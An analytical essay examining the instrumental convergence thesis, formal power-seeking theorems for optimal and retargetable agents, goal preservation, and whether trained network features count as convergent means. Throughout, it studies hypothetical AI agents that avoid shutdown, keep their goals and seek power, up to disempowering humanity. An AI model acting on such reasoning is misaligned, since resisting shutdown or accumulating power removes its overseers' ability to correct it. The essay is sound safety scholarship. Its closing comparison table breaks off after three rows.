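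Something can help an agent reach its goals without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that having a billionaire's wealth might help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to seek it, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might well fail. An agent also has no reason to choose a useful means when a better one is available. *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which you have no reason to buy if you can get one for $400. A spare battery would help the delivery robot, but if fetching it takes an hour and the charger is next door, the robot should use the charger.

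An agent can also fail to do something it has a reason to do, perhaps because it doesn't know about the means or reasons badly. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, desire-based theories imply that a madman ought to intend the means to his mad ends, while value-based theories presumably don't. Intending them could still be coherent for him, and coherence is what matters for predicting an agent's behavior.

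### What the agent must already have

For the thesis to apply, an agent needs a final goal, some grasp of which actions lead to which results, and a way of choosing that uses both. The usual formal model contains all three. An agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

U scores the outcomes and represents the final goal. P gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes the action, so it represents the agent's understanding of which means lead to which ends.

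Suppose a robot with a low battery estimates that it has a 60% chance of delivering its parcel if it sets off now and a 95% chance if it charges first. If a delivery is worth 1 and a failure 0, the expected utilities are 0.6 and 0.95, so it charges. A stock-counting robot has a different utility function, but its chances of success with and without charging may be similar, in which case it will charge too. A program will see extra computing power as useful only if it understands that it is a program and that such programs achieve more with more computing power.

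The charger has no value of its own in this calculation. *Instrumental convergence* compares this with buying a plane ticket. Everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they had an urge to buy tickets. For the same reason, an agent will drop a convergent subgoal when it stops being useful. A chess program usually protects its pawns but will give one up if that makes checkmate more likely.

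The thesis also describes a default that allows exceptions. An agent built with a modest goal and a penalty for having large effects on the world might acquire only the resources it needed. The thesis also needs a definition of what makes something useful for a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin considers two kinds of account of what it is to promote a goal, one based on probability and one based on fit, and argues that neither supports the more alarming versions of the thesis.

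### Counting three outcomes

How could anyone show that a means serves most goals, when there are infinitely many possible goals? Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, start with a small case from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can go on to reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that these are the only three ways the game can end, that he can reach whichever he chooses, and that he cares only about how it ends. Leaving out ties, he could rank the endings in six ways:

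| Best | Second | Worst | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Cherry | Apple | Dies |
| Death | Apple | Cherry | Dies |
| Cherry | Death | Apple | Stays alive |
| Cherry | Apple | Death | Stays alive |
| Apple | Death | Cherry | Stays alive |
| Apple | Cherry | Death | Stays alive |

Four of the six rankings favour staying alive, because in those four Pac-Man can reach his favourite ending only by going right. None of the rankings gives survival any value in itself, and in two of the four he prefers dying to eating one of the fruits.

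Swapping endings gives the same result and works better in larger cases. In a ranking with death at the top, swapping death with the cherry puts the cherry at the top, and swapping death with the apple puts the apple there. Each ranking that favours death therefore gives two that favour life, and no two swaps produce the same ranking. With n endings that require staying alive and death as the only other ending, the share of rankings that favour life is n/(n + 1), or about 99% when n is 100.

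The later choice between fruits does all the work. If the apple is removed, only two rankings remain, and one of them favours death.

### From three endings to optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extends this reasoning to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts over many steps. The model has a finite set of states and a set of actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of moving to each possible next state. A reward function assigns each state a number. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. An optimal policy earns the highest possible expected total of discounted rewards.

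Here "most goals" has a precise and rather unusual meaning. A reward function's rewards can be assigned to the states in different ways, and the table above lists every way for Pac-Man's three endings. Action A is better than action B for most reward functions if, whichever reward function we start with, A does better than B in at least as many of these assignments as B does better than A. Turner and colleagues define this for probability distributions over reward functions, which include single reward functions as a special case.

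"Most" can therefore mean exactly half, although the paper also gives conditions under which some lists have a clear majority for A. The result doesn't imply that most of the goals engineers would actually choose favour A. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every reassignment equal weight, though some may be much more likely in practice.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it for each state s:

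POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V\* is the highest total reward that an agent can expect starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A permanently shut-down robot stays in one state, so its power is ½, the average of a single random reward. A robot that can either stay where it is or move to one other place and stay there can pick the better of two random rewards, so its power is ⅔.

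Turner and colleagues prove that if the options in one state include a relabelled copy of the options in another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. Under somewhat stricter conditions, going where there are more options is also optimal for most reward functions. The results need less symmetry in the environment when agents care about their average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). For any given state, most reward functions won't lead such an agent to stay there forever. A warehouse robot might pause in the middle of the floor, but it probably wouldn't settle there. Because the robot can't leave shutdown once it enters, most reward functions make it optimal never to enter that state.

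The tendency to keep options open applies to the full game of Pac-Man, where immediate death rules out thousands of other endings. It also applies to harmless behaviour. A robot crossing a room that contains a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because it can't undo the damage and would lose options. But the tendency depends on the agent looking ahead. At γ = 0, the agent cares only about the next reward. If all rewards are drawn from the same distribution, it is then as likely to favour a next state with many exits as one with few.

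Seeking power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where most reward functions favor other actions, because power depends on the average reward an agent could get, which a few very large rewards can raise. Their theorems cover only agents that see the whole state and act optimally, which trained systems rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli drop the optimality requirement by studying procedures whose outcome can be redirected. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.

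### How strong the bias is

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He assumes that how strongly she desires each complete way the world could go is random and independent of her other desires, and that she is no more likely to favor one than another. Unlike Pac-Man, she can also care about what she does on the way to an outcome. She might want to calculate the digits of π and dislike stopping to gather resources.

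If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. We therefore could not predict better than chance whether she would gather resources. When she has more options or will face later choices, Gallow finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later.

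The bias against chance comes from averaging. An act with a certain result is worth whatever Sia thinks of that result, which may be wonderful or terrible. The value of an act with many possible results is an average, so it tends to be middling, and a middling act is seldom the best of three or more. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

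√( Σ P(W)² )

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. That is 1 for a certain result, 0.71 for two equally likely results and 0.32 for ten. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses the most predictable of three acts about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. Becoming more intelligent might even count as leaving more to chance, if Sia can't foresee what a cleverer version of herself would do.

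The bias in the Pac-Man count is the one towards later choices. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one tomorrow. She will take today's prize only if she prefers it to every later one. With ten equally promising prizes, she would wait nine times out of ten.

However, Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once. If she picks a plan at random and sticks to it, she will probably play, so the same bias that keeps Pac-Man alive could lead to her death. Even where a bias favours survival, survival may still be unlikely. Few people asked to pick a number up to a billion will say 500,000,000, even though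 they are more likely to say it than 456,034.

Much of this disagreement is about which goals count as typical. Under Gallow's assumptions, knowing that Sia loves a world with 1,000 paperclips gives us no information about how she feels about one with 1,001. *Instrumental convergence* instead counts goals that have a short description, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and calls a strategy convergent if it seems best for at least 90% of them. Under such goals, a simple rule often determines the value of many worlds, and extra resources are more likely to help an agent whose goal can always be achieved to a greater degree. Gallow's result is therefore a strong objection to deriving the thesis from complete ignorance of an agent's goals, but a weaker objection to a version limited to simple, open-ended goals. That version still needs evidence that agents will have such goals.

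### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

Gallow finds keeping one's goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In his example, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or take on new desires that will make her choose a. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of a and b she now prefers. She has reason to change them only if she now prefers getting a with new desires to getting either a or b with her current ones. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

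There are exceptions. If Sia wants only to press a certain button, and pressing it would change what she wants, she serves her present goal by accepting the change.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals even in ordinary cases. Suppose a robot has the goal of delivering parcels and abandons it at one o'clock. Before then, it takes every step the goal requires. Afterwards it no longer has the goal, so at no time does it neglect the means to a goal it has. The change would be irrational only if the robot had poor reasons for choosing its new end, but the instrumental convergence thesis concerns the choice of means. This argument is compatible with the fact that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely.

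One reply is that the robot still has its goal when it decides whether to abandon it. If it expects to deliver 100 parcels by keeping the goal and none by giving it up, and it compares these results by its present standards, it will keep the goal. This prediction does not depend on whether giving up the goal would be irrational. The timing problem is therefore a good objection to deriving goal preservation from rationality alone, but a weaker objection to predicting it in agents that plan ahead in this way. A robot that cares only about its current delivery has no such reason to protect its goals for tomorrow.

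### When power can rank an agent's options

Gallow also warns that the claim about power can become trivial. If "power" means being able to achieve one's ends at no cost, then power is useful by definition, but the same is true of anything free, such as free birthday candles. Tarsney replies with definitions that don't depend on the agent's own ends. He represents a position by the set of lotteries available from it, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. He considers an agent with random goals, assuming only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no goal is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the agent's desires for different outcomes are independent.

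If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some more, the agent is more likely to choose the position with the larger range. If that range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney also compares positions that offer different outcomes, by relabelling the outcomes in one to match those in the other. If the larger range extends beyond the relabelled one in every direction, the agent is still more likely to choose the larger, but not certain to.

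These results imply that agents may take risks for power. Suppose a robot has a 60% chance of getting what it wants now and would have a 90% chance in a stronger position. Even if failing to reach that position would leave it with no chance, it should try as long as the risk of failure is below one in three, since (1 − ⅓) × 0.9 = 0.6. Tarsney also connects the results to items on Bostrom's list. If an agent ceases to exist, the world is left with one lottery over outcomes, and the agent could probably have produced roughly the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, since it can always ignore what it learns.

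Real choices usually involve giving something up, though, and then neither range includes the other. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions can predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise one outcome to a probability of ½ and leaves the others at ⅙ each. Which is more powerful depends on what the agent wants:

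| Agent | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1 | ⅚ |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | ⅓ | ½ |

Agents that are easy to please want protection from disaster, while agents that are hard to please want a better chance of a rare success. We can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing which kind is more common.

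The problem largely disappears when an agent could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Both agents in the table would want such power, but how much they would risk for it depends on how well they expect to do without it. Suppose the power is worth 0.99 and a failed attempt is worth 0. An agent that expects 0.3 without the power should try if its chance of success is above about 30%, while an agent that expects 0.95 should try only if its chance is above about 96%. The thesis is therefore more informative about an agent that could plausibly come to control almost everything than about one among many rivals, where seeking power has serious drawbacks and rarely gains an agent much.

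An agent might also dislike the act of seeking power. Tarsney thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so this possibility weakens the predictions without reversing them. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

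### How much power agents would seek

Thorstad says arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe need to show that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek so much power that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity, not just that they tend to prefer more power to less. He points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an agent that would find power useful may also care about things that weigh against seeking it.

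The theorem about shutdown doesn't close this gap, because an agent might resist being switched off without wanting to control anyone. Thorstad argues that the result belongs later in the argument, as a reply to people who say we could simply switch off an AI that was trying to take over.

He also challenges the counting. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the Pac-Man case, if meeting the ghost gave him a choice of five dreams instead of one death, five of his seven possible endings would be on the ghost's side, so about 71% of rankings would favour going left, towards the ghost.

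Accepting this result implies that engineers could avoid the danger by building a Dreamland. It seems better to answer that a sensible agent would see that the dreams are all much the same and value them alike. But this answer gives up the assumption that the count relied on, that an agent's desire for one state could just as easily have been for any other. Counting states is informative only if we have some independent reason to treat them as separate things that an agent might care about.

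Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearranged versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone with the opposite preference would rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become such a person, and considering more crimes wouldn't make it more likely. *Instrumental convergence*, a paper favourable to the thesis, makes a similar point: if you treasure a particular oak tree, you won't cut it down just because the wood would be useful for most other goals.

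The case for catastrophe is stronger for particular kinds of goals. Bostrom argues that an agent whose only goal was to calculate digits of π would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats, and that people could be both resources and threats. *Instrumental convergence* adds that an unopposed paperclip maximiser able to convert all the matter within reach into paperclips would choose another plan only if it expected to make at least as many that way. Both arguments assume an agent that has a goal without limits and cares about nothing else. Tarsney observes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming. He sees this as a reason to study how the agent's goals arise and what it would give up by seeking power, which his theorems leave open.

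### What the thesis leaves open

Bostrom combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. An agent could be extremely intelligent and want only to make paperclips or dance the Macarena. But a goal can be possible without being as likely as any other. Gallow mentions that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than one of the countless alternatives, and he assumes random desires only for the sake of argument. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals either.

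The thesis also doesn't explain how an agent came to have its goals or establish whether a given system has any. *Instrumental convergence* treats it as a claim about the whole range of possible agents, not a forecast of what a particular laboratory will build. Engineers might deliberately create an agent that doesn't seek resources, and we can't use the thesis to predict whether they will try or succeed.

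An agent may also show convergent behaviour without having worked out that it is useful. A pure paperclip maximiser would seek information as an instrumental subgoal, only when it expected that to lead to more paperclips. People also seek information, but they are curious even about things they will never use, because curiosity evolved as a separate drive that doesn't depend on calculating how useful each fact is.

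## Whether products of training can be instrumentally convergent

Curiosity helps people with many goals, but a curious child isn't carrying out a plan to achieve them. Training may produce useful traits in a similar way. Many image networks contain edge detectors, units that respond where a light patch meets a dark one, and edges help with finding doors, reading labels and avoiding people. In a 2021 online exchange with Richard Ngo, Alexander Turner, who led the work on power-seeking optimal policies, doubted that it makes sense to call such traits instrumentally convergent. He thought that we can't speak of instrumentality from the system's perspective if a trait isn't goal-directed behaviour. His example was the claim that edge detectors are "robustly instrumental", his preferred term for instrumentally convergent, for some network and dataset.

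A means is a means to something, and usually for someone. So what are edge detectors instrumental to, and for whom? The claim could mean at least four things:

1. The training process adopts edge detectors as a means to a low loss.
2. Edge detectors lower the loss under many objectives, and training keeps them for that reason.
3. Edge detectors serve the developers' aims.
4. Developers can redirect training by changing its objective, and most objectives lead to networks with edge detectors.

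### Whether training chooses means

An agent chooses something as a means only if it has an end, predicts that the means will serve that end, and bases its choice on the prediction. We can check for all three conditions in a network small enough to train by hand. Suppose a single unit takes two neighbouring pixels as input, each either dark (0) or light (1). It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. It should output 1 when the left pixel is dark and the right one is light, and 0 when the pixels match. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, both weights start at zero, and the step size is 0.5.

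| Update | Weight on left pixel | Weight on right pixel | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −0.375 | 0.625 | 0.10 |
| After many updates | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The final unit subtracts the left pixel from the right one, which makes it an edge detector. But each update used only two slopes, one for each weight. The calculation never included a description of an edge detector, a prediction of what one would do, or a comparison with another solution.

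Biologists have long made the same point about natural selection. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, agrees that selection can only filter the variation that happens to arise, and he quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's remark that its dynamics include no foresight. Gradient descent is somewhat more directed, because each update moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, whereas mutations arise whether or not they would help. But the gradient only describes how the loss changes very close to the current parameters.

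Dennett thinks this separates selection from a human designer only by degree, since an unimaginative engineer also adopts whatever solution comes to mind and may miss a better one. That may be right, but the difference is large here, because an engineer can think about an edge detector before building it and decide against it if a cheaper sensor would do. In the two-pixel example, nothing represents the finished detector until the weights form one.

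People can still talk about selection as though it were an agent, "Mother Nature", who wants organisms to be fit. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that attributing beliefs to her explains nothing, because she simply does what she desires. Similarly, saying that gradient descent "wants" a low loss is a colourful way to describe the update rule. Adding that it "believes" edge detectors will help explains nothing more, although choosing them as a means would require such a belief.

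The products of a process can have goals even if the process has none. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) notes that Darwinism rules out a goal-directed evolutionary process but is compatible with goal-directed behavior in organisms. Wilson, in a review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, reports that Okasha thinks treating evolved organisms as agents is justified, but that treating selection itself as an agent often leads to confusion. The equivalent for AI would be to ask about the goals of the trained robot instead of the goals of gradient descent.

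### An optimising system without means

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* offers a better case for attributing an end to training itself. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on the loss (x² − 2)². Starting from an estimate of 1 with a step size of 0.001, the first update gives 1.004, and the estimate eventually settles at 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next update gives 2.916, and the estimate moves back towards the same answer.

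Gradient descent counts as an optimising system in this sense, but so do a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a tree that regrows lost branches without intending to. According to *Defining optimization*, most attempted definitions will count very simple systems that settle into one state. Philosophers of biology had the same problem. According to Okasha, Ernest Nagel defined goal-directed systems as those that can reach an end from several starting points and despite disturbances. He then had to add another condition to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

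A system can reach a target without choosing the means, and an obstacle distinguishes it from a system that does choose. Flint compares a ball in a valley with a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If there is a barrier in the valley, a ball on its own stops at the barrier, but the robot can lift its ball over.

We can put a barrier in the way of the square-root program by changing its loss to (x² − 2)² + x/2. The loss now has two minima, one near x = 1.38, where it is about 0.7, and a lower one near x = −1.44, where it is about −0.7. Starting from 1, gradient descent settles at the first. To reach the lower one, it would have to pass through a region where the loss is about 4. A planner that could predict both results would accept this temporary increase in loss, just as a robot accepts a delay to charge its battery.

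Practical training methods sometimes get over such humps, because they calculate each slope from a random sample of the data or carry some momentum from earlier steps. They do this without predicting what is on the other side, just as a heavy ball can roll over a small bump.

Trained networks don't have to share this limitation. A robot rewarded for the number of parcels it delivers over a whole day can learn to lose ten minutes at the charger now to deliver more later. Training proceeds through a series of local adjustments and can't itself accept a present loss for a future gain, but it can produce a robot that does.

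### Kept because of what it did

We can explain what a trait is for even if no one chose it. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is an effect that helps explain why the thing is there. Philosophers usually call this a selected effect. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a more detailed version. Roughly, an item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function, and it exists because they did. A heart's function is to pump blood because ancestral hearts, by pumping blood, helped spread the genes that build hearts.

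This definition depends on a thing's history, not on what it can do now. A broken can opener still has the function of opening cans. Millikan also imagines an exact double of you, formed when molecules come together by accident. The double's heart would pump but have no function, because it would not be there as a result of what earlier hearts did.

A trained edge detector may not have the kind of history that Millikan's definition requires. Training adjusts one network instead of breeding many, so the detector isn't obviously a copy of earlier ones. A gradient also measures what would happen if the detector were slightly stronger, while Millikan's definition concerns what earlier items actually did. Reinforcement learning is a closer match, since many of its methods strengthen actions that the system has tried and that led to reward. Millikan explicitly includes learned behaviours, so it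 seems reasonable to include at least some products of training.

The accidental double also has a counterpart in AI. Suppose the random starting weights of the two-pixel unit happen to be −1 and 1. The unit detects edges perfectly from the start, and training doesn't change it because the loss is already zero. When the weights are drawn, the unit is useful but has no selected effect. By contrast, if engineers copy a trained detector into a second robot because it works, the copy fits Millikan's definition well. Researchers can't tell from the finished weights alone whether they came from training, copying or luck.

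*Functional Analysis and Etiology* takes up an objection from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who argues that what a heart does can't explain why it is there, because it has to be there before it can do anything. The two-pixel example suggests an answer. After the second update, the unit already responded a little more to edges than to evenly lit patches, and strengthening that response lowered the loss further. So what the weak early detector did helps explain why a stronger one exists later. It can't explain where the first slight preference for edges came from, which in a real network may depend on the random initial weights.

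Training can strengthen a trait that did not itself contribute to success. *Does teleology hang on in Venice* quotes a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in 1984 between selection *of* a kind of object and selection *for* a property: the object is selected because it has the property that causes success. For example, a robot's edge detector might also respond strongly to striped shirts. If nobody wore a striped shirt during training, that response never affected the loss, so there was selection of a unit that responds to stripes but no selection for that response.

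Some of the similarity between networks was not selected by training. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that untrained language models are already alike by some measures.

Researchers could test whether training keeps edge detectors because of what they do. They could blur every training picture so that edges carry no information, and see whether fewer detectors form. They could also remove the detectors halfway through training and see whether training rebuilds them. Jeong and colleagues made a similar change to the embeddings of networks learning to combine rearrangements, and training reversed it.

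To be instrumentally convergent, a trait must also help under many objectives. If the two-pixel unit is trained to output the average brightness instead, both its weights end at 0.5 and it doesn't detect edges. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four architectures, but these were image classifiers, so the finding is stronger evidence about changes of design than about changes of objective. To test directly whether curve detectors are instrumentally convergent, researchers would have to train networks of one design on many visual tasks and check each time whether removing the detectors raised the loss.

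### A reason that nobody had

On the selected-effects account, there seems to be a good reason for a network to have edge detectors, because edges mark the outlines of objects, which matter for many tasks. This raises the question of whose reason it is. *Nature's Mind* (2005) discusses the same question about ants, which carry dead nestmates out of the nest. The ants respond to a chemical and have no concept of death or hygiene, yet the behaviour keeps the nest clean. The essay quotes Dennett's answer to who recognised that this would work: "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody."

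Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale, meaning one that explains why a trait succeeds even if no mind ever considered it. The term fits Olah and colleagues' "high-low frequency" detectors especially well, because few people would have thought of them before finding them in networks. So edge detectors can help lower the loss without being useful to anyone.

The rationale is a convenient summary of why similar detectors might appear in networks whose individual weights all differ. Once we know how the weights changed and how they affected the loss, calling this a "reason" doesn't improve our predictions. The rationale is misleading only if we treat it as a further cause that guided the updates.

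An agent drops a means it has chosen when it learns that the means no longer helps, but a trait that training has kept doesn't go away for that reason. If the delivery robot is moved to a completely dark warehouse, where it has to find its way by sonar, its edge detectors stay as they were. They might disappear if engineers continued to train the network, but learning that the warehouse is dark won't remove them. The same test applies to behaviour. A robot that goes to the charger as a means should stop going once it learns that a new battery never runs down, while one that goes out of habit may carry on.

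Another difference is that a trait can have a function, while goals belong to whole organisms. Okasha points out that we can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. The same is true of an edge detector. Okasha argues that we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits mostly serve a single overall end. An ant infected with a liver fluke lacks some of this unity. It forages as usual, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass, where a sheep is likely to eat it. This helps the parasite complete its life cycle but doesn't benefit the ant.

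Wilson replies that unity comes in degrees, since people have conflicting motives and we still treat them as agents. Networks are probably unified to varying degrees too. In the chess network that Sandmann and colleagues studied, some layers found a winning sacrifice and later ones replaced it with a quiet move. A network can therefore have many parts that training kept because they helped, without those parts forming one agent with one goal.

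Even when a system has a goal, it needn't match the selected effect. Okasha discusses plankton that swim up and down as the light changes. Wright thought the goal of this behaviour was to keep the light constant and its function was something else, which Okasha suggests is probably to avoid predators. Similarly, a robot might learn to head for the green lamp on its charger. The function of this behaviour is to recharge the battery, but the robot's goal, if it has one, could be to reach the lamp.

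### Means that developers choose

Developers do have goals, make predictions and choose between options, so part of a network can be instrumental for them in the ordinary sense. For example, a team building a robot to deliver parcels and a team building one to count stock might both start from the same trained image network because it already detects edges. This would be real instrumental convergence, with the two teams as the agents. Their choice wouldn't be independent evidence that edge detectors form under different objectives, since both robots would have inherited them from one network.

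Developers can't choose a feature as a means if they don't know it exists. They usually choose an architecture, some data and an objective, and find out about the features later, if at all. They may still intend the network as a whole to do a job. On Millikan's account, an item can get a function from whatever produced it, so a network built to find doors could have that function even if it never finds one. That doesn't mean every part of the network contributes to what the developers wanted.

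A feature can be useful to training without being useful to the network's developers. Training keeps the fragile image features that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust because they lower the loss. These features help developers who care only about accuracy on ordinary pictures, but work against developers who also need the robot to cope with a tampered sign.

### Redirecting a training process

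The remaining interpretation of the claim concerns how the result of training changes with the objective. Turner and Tadepalli call a process retargetable if changing one of its inputs, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Flint had used the word in a similar sense for physical systems. A few changes to the memory of a robot moving a vase can make it take the vase somewhere else, but no change that small will make a ball rolling into a valley end up in a different place.

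Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. They ask whether training tends to produce policies that leave the first room. Let r be a reward setting, which gives a value to each possible result, and let φ be a fixed way of swapping those values around. Training is retargetable from staying to leaving if some φ meets this condition for every r:

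if P(stay | r) > P(leave | r), then P(stay | φ(r)) < P(leave | φ(r))

Here P is the probability that training with the given rewards yields a policy that stays or leaves. In the proof, the swap φ turns every setting that favours staying into one that favours leaving, and it never turns two settings into the same one. So, among the rearrangements of any reward setting, at least as many favour leaving as staying. If there are n suitable swaps that never lead to the same setting, at least n times as many favour leaving as staying. The Pac-Man count of three endings is the case n = 2.

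Suppose the reward depends only on what the player is holding at the end. The first room contains a key, and an algorithm that can explore three more rooms may also find a sword. If the algorithm produces a policy that takes the key and stays, Turner and Tadepalli infer that the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping their values would then make the algorithm produce a policy that leaves to get the sword. But the player in their example can end up with both items, so a perfect learner would leave the first room regardless of which item was worth more, as long as both had some value. The swap therefore matters only for imperfect learners.

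The result depends on how good the algorithm is. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so rearranging the item values won't get it out. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that can return to places it has found and explore from there, is probably much more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to retarget, because developers want algorithms that can learn many tasks. If so, more capable algorithms would have a stronger tendency to leave the room.

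What the reward depends on also matters. The player has five possible first moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every first move except climbing down the ladder leads to death. If the reward depends only on the first move, any of the five could be the best, so most rearrangements of the rewards make a fatal move best. If the reward instead depends on where the player ends up much later, most rearrangements make climbing down best. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

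### No goals required

Turner and Tadepalli show that their result covers procedures that don't try to get a high reward. One ignores the rewards, picks a possible final screen at random, and follows some policy that leads to it. Because far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, this procedure usually leaves the room. In the three-ending version of Pac-Man, it keeps the character alive two times out of three.

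Picking a random outcome and then reaching it is different from pressing buttons at random, which would probably get the character killed early. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. The procedure has to be able to reach the outcomes it picks, but it doesn't need to prefer any of them. For example, a machine could store one recorded game for each possible final screen and replay one at random. The character leaves the first room in most of the recordings, so he usually leaves it in the replay too, even though the machine doesn't rank any ending above another. The players who made the recordings may have had goals, but the machine doesn't need a goal to choose a recording at random.

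Their theorem also covers any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes, including one that always picks the worst. Death comes last in two of the six ways to rank Pac-Man's three endings, so a Pac-Man that always chose its least favourite ending would survive in the other four, as often as one that always chose its favourite. Its survival can't be explained by its preferences being served, because it survives only to reach the ending it ranks last.

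A process can also meet the retargetability condition trivially. The random procedure never favours the smaller set of outcomes, so it meets the condition without any swap having to change anything. A process that left the room under every possible reward would meet it for the same reason, although nobody could redirect it to stay. So the theorem covers processes on which the rewards have no effect, as well as processes that the rewards do steer, with most settings steering them one way.

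Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the trained policy. This distinction resolves much of the confusion about what is instrumental for whom. The swaps happen when developers change the reward between training runs, so no single policy goes through them. A finished policy might leave the first room because it has planned a route to the sword or because it has learned a fixed series of moves, and the count is the same in both cases.

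Their definition of power-seeking is neutral in the same way. A trained policy seeks power if it moves towards states from which an optimal agent could do well under a wide range of reward functions. This describes only where the policy goes, so to call power an instrumental subgoal of the policy, we would also have to show that the policy chooses it as a means to a final goal.

Turner and Tadepalli do suggest a way to connect the two. They speculate that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals that it represents internally, and that different rewards would produce different internal goals. If so, trained agents with different goals might really choose power as a means. But they note that although reward changes a network during training, the network won't necessarily go on to pursue reward. Their theorem can't settle whether a trained agent has internal goals, because it holds either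 way.

The theorem also doesn't show how likely power-seeking is in practice. *Montezuma's Revenge* has four kinds of item, so there are at most 24 ways to rearrange their values, and developers may have good reasons to use only a few of these arrangements. The argument about reinforcement learning in the game is partly informal, and the researchers don't see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states, which may well include the real world.

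### Four traits compared

The answer varies by trait. In the table, "survival drive" means a trained policy's lasting tendency to avoid shutdown or destruction.

| Trait | Does training choose it as a means? | Does training keep it because it lowers loss or raises reward under many objectives? | Does it serve the developers? | Do most objectives produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detectors | No | Probably, for visual tasks | Usually | Plausibly, for tasks where outlines matter |
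| Non-robust features | No | Yes for ordinary accuracy, but perhaps not across tasks | For accuracy, but not for resistance to tampering | Unknown, and adversarial training can remove many |
| Internal search | No | Possibly, for varied and difficult tasks | Depends on what it searches for | Unknown |
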